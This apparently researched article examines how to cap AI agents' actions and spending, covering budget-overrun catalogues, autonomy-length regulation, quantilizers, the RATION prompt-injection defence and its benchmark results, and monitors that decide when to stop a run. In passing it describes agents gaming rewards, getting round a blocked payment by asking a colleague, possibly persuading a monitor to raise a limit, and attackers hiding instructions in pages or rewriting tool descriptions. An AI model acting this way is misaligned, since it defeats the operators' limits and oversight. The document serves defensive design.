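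In another experiment, two agents wrote and reviewed code for 70 programming problems. Ye and Tan ran each problem once with a limit of 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision, and once with no token limit and up to six rounds. The limits cut average use by 90%, from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. The success rate fell from 60% to 52.9%, but 70 problems are too few to tell whether the drop was real or due to chance. The agents with limits also received reminders of their remaining budget. Their average use was so far below 50,000 tokens that the reminders and the three-round cap may have reduced use more than the token limit did.

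### Why budget counters fail

Khan's main contribution is a catalogue of 63 confirmed cases in which agents overran their budgets between 2023 and 2026. The cases come from public reports about 21 software projects for building or running agents. Another 47 entries mostly concern missing budget features. The cases involve the cost of running language models, not harm to outsiders, but a payment ledger can fail for many of the same reasons.

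The most common cause was an agent that kept retrying, which accounted for 27 of the 110 entries. Another 22 involved costs that the operator couldn't see properly, 12 involved software with no overall budget, and 11 involved agents handing work to other agents. These numbers are rough, since a second reader agreed only moderately with how Khan had assigned the causes. Because Khan searched for words such as "budget" and "infinite loop", the catalogue shows that overruns recur across projects but not how common they are.

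Some operators limited the number of calls or turns when they wanted to limit cost. In Khan's tests with one small dollar budget, such limits let spending reach almost 14 times the budget, because some calls cost much more than others.

Two of the tools that Khan tested tracked dollars, but only after each call had finished, so they allowed one call that went over the budget before refusing the next. A payments agent with the same flaw would check its limit after sending the money.

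Counters can also miss part of the cost. Some AI companies' usage reports have left out charges, and some models' hidden reasoning is billed but not covered by a limit on the length of the answer. In one case, the component that tracked an agent's work used up to 2 million tokens in a single call. A payments ledger would also miss spending if it recorded transfers but not bank fees, or if a colleague could pay suppliers from the same account without using the ledger.

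The remedies can be simple. For a single agent, a four-line Python counter kept spending within budget as reliably as Khan's own tool when both used the same cost estimates. The important steps were to estimate the cost cautiously and check the budget before the call. But Khan's default estimates reserved four to six times the actual cost, so agents using them may have to stop with money left.

### Regulating agents by how long they act alone

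Osogami wants governments to limit how many actions an advanced agent can take without human involvement. Some existing and proposed rules instead use the amount of computation that went into training a model as a sign of how dangerous it is. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Osogami argues that training computation is a poor guide to the danger of agents whose abilities come largely from reasoning while they work.

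He starts from the premise that developers can exclude actions that are obviously dangerous by themselves, but can't be sure that thousands or millions of permitted actions will be safe together. In the simplest version of his rule, an agent may take *T* actions in a row once there is enough evidence that all sequences of *T* − 1 actions carry very low risk. If it needs more than *T*, it must consult a person and continue under careful supervision. Developers would tell a regulator which actions the agent can take, how long it can act alone and what evidence shows that shorter sequences are safe.

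The main attraction is that the regulator doesn't need to predict every possible catastrophe or observe the state of the whole world. Agents' actions are much easier to record. The proposal would also require developers to state a limit and defend it, which the developers of many projects in Khan's catalogue apparently never did.

The evidence is harder to obtain than the rule suggests because nobody can test every sequence of actions. An agent with ten possible actions can combine them into 10 billion sequences of length ten and 100 billion of length eleven. Evidence about *T* − 1 actions also doesn't reveal a threshold at *T*, such as the transfer that leaves too little for wages. Osogami acknowledges that length is not a direct measure of risk and that a longer sequence isn't always more dangerous, but argues that longer sequences allow more outcomes, including more dangerous ones.

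A limit also depends on what counts as one action. Osogami suggests counting only actions with tangible effects, such as calls to outside software, and leaving out the steps of an agent's reasoning. But developers would propose both the list of actions and the way to count them. He expects them to choose definitions that let their agents do useful work, and the same incentive could encourage them to combine many steps into one action. A developer might define "pay all outstanding invoices" as a single action. The regulator would have to check for this, as Chen's system does by inspecting the contents of a call.

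Osogami would count all the actions of agents that work together as one connected group. A central controller could keep the count, or the agents could report their actions to one another. He says he has no solution for agents that end up collaborating by chance. The July incident suggests that this gap matters, because a regulator would probably have counted those 1,200 agents separately. A shared ledger kept by the operator would at least include all the operator's agents, whether or not anyone expected them to cooperate.

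Osogami also suggests that an agent could track its own actions and shut itself down at the limit, with legal penalties for developers who break the rules. This relies on the agent to count correctly and stop. A regulator could instead require developers to keep the count outside the agent, where an inspector could check it.

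## Choosing the number and deciding what happens when it is reached

Once a company knows what to count and keeps the count where its agents can't change it, it has to choose a limit. It can work back from the largest loss it would accept, copy what a person would do in the same job, or look at how much the agent has needed on past runs.

### Working back from a tolerable loss

If *L* is the largest total harm the company will accept and *h* is the harm from each action, the limit is

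*n* = *L*/*h*.

One transfer can lose at most $200. A company that would accept a loss of $5,000 can therefore allow 25 transfers, and this limit holds whatever goes wrong.

Most transfers lose nothing, so the company might prefer to base the limit on the average loss. It then needs a cautious upper estimate of that average, such as one using the 95% upper bound on the failure rate from testing. After 300 clean tests, that bound is 1%, so the average loss is at most $2 per transfer and the limit is 2,500 transfers. After 3,000 clean tests, the estimated loss would fall to 20 cents and the limit would rise to 25,000.

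These higher limits keep only the average loss below $5,000. If the agent loaded a corrupted supplier list, it could lose $500,000 in 2,500 transfers. A company that couldn't survive that loss should set *h* to the full $200.

The same method gives a rate limit. With a burst allowance *b*, a refill rate *r* and a correction delay *D*, the loss is at most (*b* + *rD*)*h*. Setting this equal to *L* gives

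*r* = (*L*/*h* − *b*)/*D*.

If the company needs three days to notice a problem and allows a burst of 4 transfers, it can allow (25 − 4)/3 = 7 more a day.

Radiation protection has worked this way for decades. Regulators assume that a worker's added cancer risk rises in proportion to the total dose. In 1990 the International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose advice most countries' rules follow, recommended that workers receive no more than 20 millisieverts a year, averaged over five years, and no more than 50 in any single year.

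The commission estimated that 1,000 mSv adds about 4 percentage points to a worker's risk of dying from cancer, and judged that nobody should receive much more than that dose in a working life. Spread over the 47 years from age 18 to 65, that is about 21 mSv a year. In the formula, *L* is a 4% lifetime risk and *h* is 0.004% per mSv.

The commission could use data to estimate the risk from each dose, but it had to judge how much risk a worker should have to accept, just as a finance director uses judgement in choosing $5,000. It lowered its earlier limit of 50 mSv a year after new studies of atomic bomb survivors raised its estimate of the risk. A company should likewise lower its limit if its estimate of *h* rises, even if its own agent has done nothing wrong.

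The dose limit has the usual weakness of a fixed window. A worker could receive 50 mSv in each of the last two years of one five-year period and the first two years of the next, for a total of 200 mSv in four years. The commission also asks employers to keep doses as far below the limit as they reasonably can, and an operator could likewise ask its agents to stay as far below their action limits as they reasonably can.

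### Copying ordinary behaviour

A company that can't estimate *h* might start from the rate it already accepts. If its clerk used to make 30 transfers a day, it could allow the agent 30 a day. But this copies the clerk's pace without the clerk's judgement about which invoices to pay.

A quantilizer copies the choices as well. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it in a paper that MIRI announced in *New paper* (2015). She was concerned about agents that maximise a goal that leaves out something important, such as an agent that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a trusted range of behaviour, such as everything the clerk might do. It ranks these options by how well they serve the goal and picks one at random from the top share *q* (the best tenth if *q* is 10%).

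*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, compares this to taking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The choice is very likely safe even though nobody has inspected the apples. An agent that searched as hard as it could for the most extreme apple might find only bad ones.

The guarantee follows from simple arithmetic. Discarding the worst 90% of the options makes each remaining one at most ten times as likely as before. If the clerk chooses option *a* with probability *P*(*a*), the quantilizer's probability *Q*(*a*) is at most *P*(*a*)/*q*. For any cost *c*(*a*) that is never negative, it follows that

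Σ *Q*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ *P*(*a*)*c*(*a*).

If the clerk's choices cost $1 on average, the quantilizer's cost at most $10. This holds even for costs that nobody thought to measure.

The guarantee becomes much weaker if the agent makes *n* choices this way, one after another. The factor of 1/*q* can apply each time, so the bound grows to (1/*q*)ⁿ. Suppose the clerk skips the check on a supplier's bank details one time in ten, at random, and a fraud succeeds once five checks in a row have been skipped. The chance that the clerk skips five in a row is 1 in 100,000. A 10% quantilizer that ranks options by speed will skip every check, because skipping is the fastest tenth of what the clerk does. After five choices the fraud is certain, 100,000 times as likely as with the clerk.

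If the quantilizer instead chose the whole series at once from the fastest tenth of the clerk's possible series, the factor of 10 would apply only once, and the chance of fraud would be at most 1 in 10,000.

This suggests another way to set a limit. If the company will accept a run up to *F* times as costly as the clerk's, the agent can make at most

ln *F*/ln(1/*q*)

separate choices. With *F* at 100, that means 2 choices when *q* is 10% and 43 when *q* is 90%. The bound is too strict for losses that simply add up. If earlier choices don't affect later risks, the total stays within 1/*q* times the clerk's, however long the run.

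Choosing the whole series at once is difficult for the payments agent. It doesn't know what invoices will arrive next week, so it would have to choose a complete policy for handling them. *Embedded Agency* also raises the question of where a trusted range of behaviour would come from. For example, records of a clerk who made 30 transfers a day don't show what is safe at 8,640 a day.

Making agents optimise less strongly also reduces their performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that it restricts their planning everywhere, and that the benefit is unlikely to justify the loss in performance. The paper says an advantage of limiting how far ahead training rewards an agent for planning is that this need not hurt performance over shorter periods. It cites Farquhar and colleagues (2025), who found that such training, combined with feedback on whether an overseer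 approves of each step, can stop language-model agents from gaming their rewards over several steps. That would remove one reason for an agent to pursue a harmful series of actions, but it wouldn't limit the total harm from honest mistakes.

### Learning the number from past runs

A company with records of past runs can set the limit near the top of what ordinary runs need. Du and colleagues' system, RATION, combines such limits with several other rules. Its main purpose is to resist indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, file or message that the agent reads.

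Before each task, a language model extracts any rules from the user's request. These can be per-action limits, such as $200 per transfer, or total limits, such as three emails in all. They can also be value constraints, which restrict a detail of an action, such as who may receive an email.

The model also assigns the task to a category, and RATION adds rules based on past runs in that category. The agent may use only the tools that appeared in those runs. It also gets separate thresholds for all tool calls, for calls that change data or contact someone outside, and for tokens. Each threshold is the level that 95% of those runs stayed within, or the highest value among them if there are fewer than 20. An unusual request that fits no category gets the loosest learned limits, because the agent may use every tool and gets the highest threshold of any category.

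Rules from the user's request and the list of tools are hard limits, while the thresholds are soft. When a call would exceed a threshold, the system holds it and asks the agent to reread the request and consider whether the call is necessary.

Du and colleagues tested RATION on four benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks and attacks. The largest, DTap, covers 14 fields, including finance, travel and customer service.

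| Benchmark | Attacks that succeeded: before, after | Tasks completed under attack: before, after | Tasks completed without attack: before, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7%, 16.5% | 65.7%, 69.1% | 80.7%, 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7%, 1.4% | 55.1%, 57.3% | 68.3%, 63.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5%, 0.0% | 58.2%, 76.9% | 86.0%, 83.6% |
| ASB | 46.8%, 0.0% | 47.5%, 59.0% | 77.8%, 80.0% |

These are good results, especially since RATION let agents finish about as much work as before. A stricter defence, which chose a small set of tools in advance, cut successful attacks on DTap to 11.2%, but agents completed only 27.3% of their tasks under attack. The results for the last three benchmarks come from an older model, GPT-4.1. The newer GPT-5.4, used for DTap, already resisted nearly every attack in AgentDyn and AgentDojo without any defence.

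To see which rules mattered, the researchers added them one group at a time. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded on AgentDyn and on DTap's telecom tasks:

| Rules in force | DTap (telecom) | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 53.7% |
| Value constraints and per-action limits | 17.2% | 22.4% |
| plus total limits from the request | 14.7% | 9.1% |
| plus the list of allowed tools | 6.4% | 5.9% |
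| plus learned thresholds | 6.4% | 1.4% |

Most of the improvement came from rules that judge one action at a time. The learned thresholds stopped no further attacks on the telecom tasks. On AgentDyn they stopped some, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 63.6% to 57.3%. The thresholds added less partly because they were tested last, when fewer attacks were left to stop.

The choice of percentile also made little difference. With thresholds at the 80th percentile, the 95th percentile or the maximum, attack success stayed between 6.4% and 6.8% on the telecom tasks and between 1.0% and 1.4% on AgentDyn.

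None of this shows how well learned thresholds would limit harm that builds up slowly. The tests mainly cover injected instructions, which tend to produce extra activity within a single task. RATION also keeps separate totals for each task, so an agent that overpaid one invoice in each of 500 tasks might never reach a threshold.

A smaller experiment is more relevant because it involved no attacker. The researchers gave an agent 12 tasks that each needed a missing web page. Without a defence, the agent went beyond the request in 10 of them, mostly by trying one web address after another. RATION prevented this in all 12, while the best alternative allowed it in 3. In 18 tasks where a website refused further requests, unsafe runs fell from 2 to none. A single retry is easy to justify, so these results are some evidence that learned limits can catch repeated actions, though they come from only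 30 tasks.

The method also needs suitable records of past requests. When Du and colleagues used artificial requests instead of real ones, security barely changed, but the share of ASB tasks completed under attack fell from 59% to 43%. A tool that accepts free-form commands is hard to limit because its calls show little about what they do. Attackers who could refine their instructions over up to 200 attempts raised their success rate on the telecom tasks to 15.7% by altering the descriptions of the agent's tools. Protecting those descriptions reduced the rate to 1.2%.

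A percentile measures what is usual, which may differ from what is safe. If every past run overpaid its suppliers, the threshold will allow the next run to do the same. The threshold can also drift upward. If the agent makes 10% more transfers each month and the company recalculates the threshold from the latest month, it will double within eight months.

The company can therefore base the warning on past runs and the hard limit on the tolerable loss. If 95% of runs need at most 18 transfers, the agent could get a warning at the 19th and stop after the 25th. If the 95th percentile were 40 transfers, ordinary runs would already risk more money than the company had said it would accept. Someone would then have to raise *L* openly or give each run less work.

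### A soft limit that keeps rising

After each intervention, RATION raises the threshold by half, so as not to interrupt the agent repeatedly at the same level of activity. After *k* interventions, a threshold that started at *N* has become

*N* × 1.5ᵏ.

Ten interventions raise the threshold about 58-fold. If the payments agent started with a threshold of 25 transfers and stated each time that the next transfer was necessary, it would have to reconsider only eight times on the way to 500 transfers and $100,000. It would reach a million transfers after 27 interventions, so the threshold slows the agent a little but doesn't limit the total.

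This design makes sense against prompt injection, where rereading the user's request may make the agent drop an attacker's instruction. It does much less when the agent believes a forged invoice is genuine, because the agent will probably give the same answer every time.

One solution is to allow only a few increases. After three, the threshold would be 84 transfers, and the system could then stop the agent. Another is to make each increase smaller than the last. If the threshold rose by a half, then a quarter, then an eighth and so on, it would never reach 60 transfers, however often the agent insisted.

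Separate thresholds also produce more false alarms than their percentiles suggest. Each flags about 5% of ordinary runs, so three can flag up to 15%. They would flag about 14% if they were independent and 5% if they always flagged the same runs. The true figure is probably between 5% and 14%, since a run with many tool calls usually uses many tokens too. In 1,000 ordinary runs a month, the company could expect 50 to 150 flagged runs. Du and colleagues mention the 99th percentile as an alternative, which would reduce this to 10 to 30.

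### What to do at the limit

RATION asks the agent to think again, but an operator has other options when the payments agent tries to make transfer 26:

| Response | What happens | Where it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | The transfer fails, but the agent can do other work | Payments that can wait | The agent may look for another route |
| Pause | The whole run stops until somebody investigates | Signs of a fault or fraud | Other work stays unfinished |
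| Ask a person | The transfer goes out if an employee approves it | A few unclear cases | Employees may approve by habit |
| Slow down | The transfer goes out after a delay | Harm that heals with time | No limit on the total |
| Hand over | An employee takes over the remaining payments | Urgent work | Somebody must have the time and know the case |

Developers were discussing several of these responses well before agents could work for days. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, suggested that agents could periodically "time out" until a person reviewed and reauthorised them. This was meant to prevent accidents when an agent ran unsupervised for longer than anyone intended. Like any time limit, a time-out doesn't cap how much a fast agent can do before the review.

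The paper also warned that an agent might get round a block by having somebody else act for it. A payments agent that can't send a 26th transfer could email a colleague and ask them to send it. The company should therefore record such requests in the same ledger.

Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also cause harm. Shavit and colleagues give the example of an agent that has sent two of the five invitations to a meeting. They suggest that an agent prepare a fallback before it starts, such as a message telling the two invitees that the meeting may not happen. A user who stops an agent should also be able to stop any other agents it has created.

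The operator can avoid many of these cases by checking the limit before a task begins. If a task needs *m* actions and undoing it could take another *u*, the agent should start only if it has at least *m* + *u* actions left. An agent allowed 8 more changes to a database shouldn't begin a job that needs 6 if undoing it could take 5.

Asking a person for approval works only if that person looks at the request. Shavit and colleagues note that people who must approve many decisions have little time to consider each, and they leave open how to stop approval from becoming a "rubber stamp". Approving everything can become a habit partly because it is usually the right decision. If the system flags 150 runs a month and only 2 contain a real problem, an employee who approves them all will be right 98.7% of the time.

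Fewer, better alarms and a visible running total would help the employee. The company could also occasionally insert forged invoices, with payment disabled, and measure how many the employee catches.

Many agents may also reach their limits at the same time. If 1,000 do and each review takes ten minutes, the company suddenly has about 167 hours of work. Shavit and colleagues describe a similar problem at a lender whose chatbot usually fails 1% of the time. A few employees can handle those cases, but not a fault that affects every customer at once.

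Some cases are urgent enough to justify an exception. Suppose the company will lose its insurance if it doesn't pay a $200 premium by midnight, and the agent has no transfers left. Delay could cost far more than the payment. The company could keep two transfers in reserve for such cases and require an employee to release them. The agent shouldn't be able to declare an emergency itself, since a fraudster could mark an invoice as urgent. These two transfers should count towards the tolerable loss, so the ordinary limit would fall to 23.

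### Stopping too early or too late

An operator could have a second AI system watch the run and decide when to stop it, instead of setting a fixed number. *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models do this, using 1,139 simulated runs in which a risk gradually develops. Each run is marked at the first sign of trouble, such as a warning that some files are critical, and at the step that leads to irreversible harm, such as deleting those files without confirmation. A monitor that stops the run between these two points has caught the problem without interrupting harmless work.

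The researchers tested 16 models, none of them among the newest. The best, GPT-4o, stopped the run in time and named the correct kind of risk in only 40.74% of cases. On average, the models stopped 46.61% of runs too early and 0.44% too late.

The low figure for late stops is only partly reassuring, because every run in the benchmark leads to harm and a monitor that always stopped at the first step would never be late. The benchmark doesn't measure how often a monitor would interrupt a run that would have ended safely. GPT-4o's lead also calls for some caution because the same model produced the first version of the labels, although a second model then labelled the runs independently and human reviewers agreed with the results 90.4% of the time.

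Particular words seem to have triggered many of the early stops. When Sun and colleagues replaced alarming terms with neutral ones, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from stopping too early to stopping at the right time in 115 runs. The term they replaced most often was "transfer", so a monitor that reacts to that word could keep interrupting the payments agent.

A ledger doesn't react to words, but it can't tell a suspicious transfer from a genuine one either.

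### The case against fixed numbers

The main objection to numerical limits is that a cap of 25 will stop the agent on a day with 26 genuine invoices but won't prevent it from causing serious harm in one action. OpenAI's long-running model broke its instructions with a single public post. An agent that knows the limit might also use its 25 actions more cleverly.

For these reasons, a limit shouldn't be the only safeguard, but it can still be a useful backstop to a monitor that judges the whole run. Suppose one run in 100 goes wrong, and a bad run loses $100,000 if nothing stops it. A monitor that stops nine out of ten bad runs before any loss reduces the average loss to $100 per run, but a bad run it misses still loses $100,000. A limit of 25 transfers without a monitor reduces the average loss to $50 per run and the worst case to $5,000. Using both reduces the average to $5, with the worst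 case still $5,000.

This calculation assumes that the limit still works when the monitor fails. This assumption is reasonable if separate software keeps the ledger, because a forged invoice that fools the monitor doesn't change the number of transfers it records. It is less reasonable if the agent can persuade the monitor to raise the limit.

A good monitor also lets the company interrupt genuine work less often. With the monitor, the company could allow 250 transfers and have the same average loss as with a limit of 25 and no monitor. But the worst run would cost $50,000, so a company that can afford to lose only $5,000 should keep the limit at 25.
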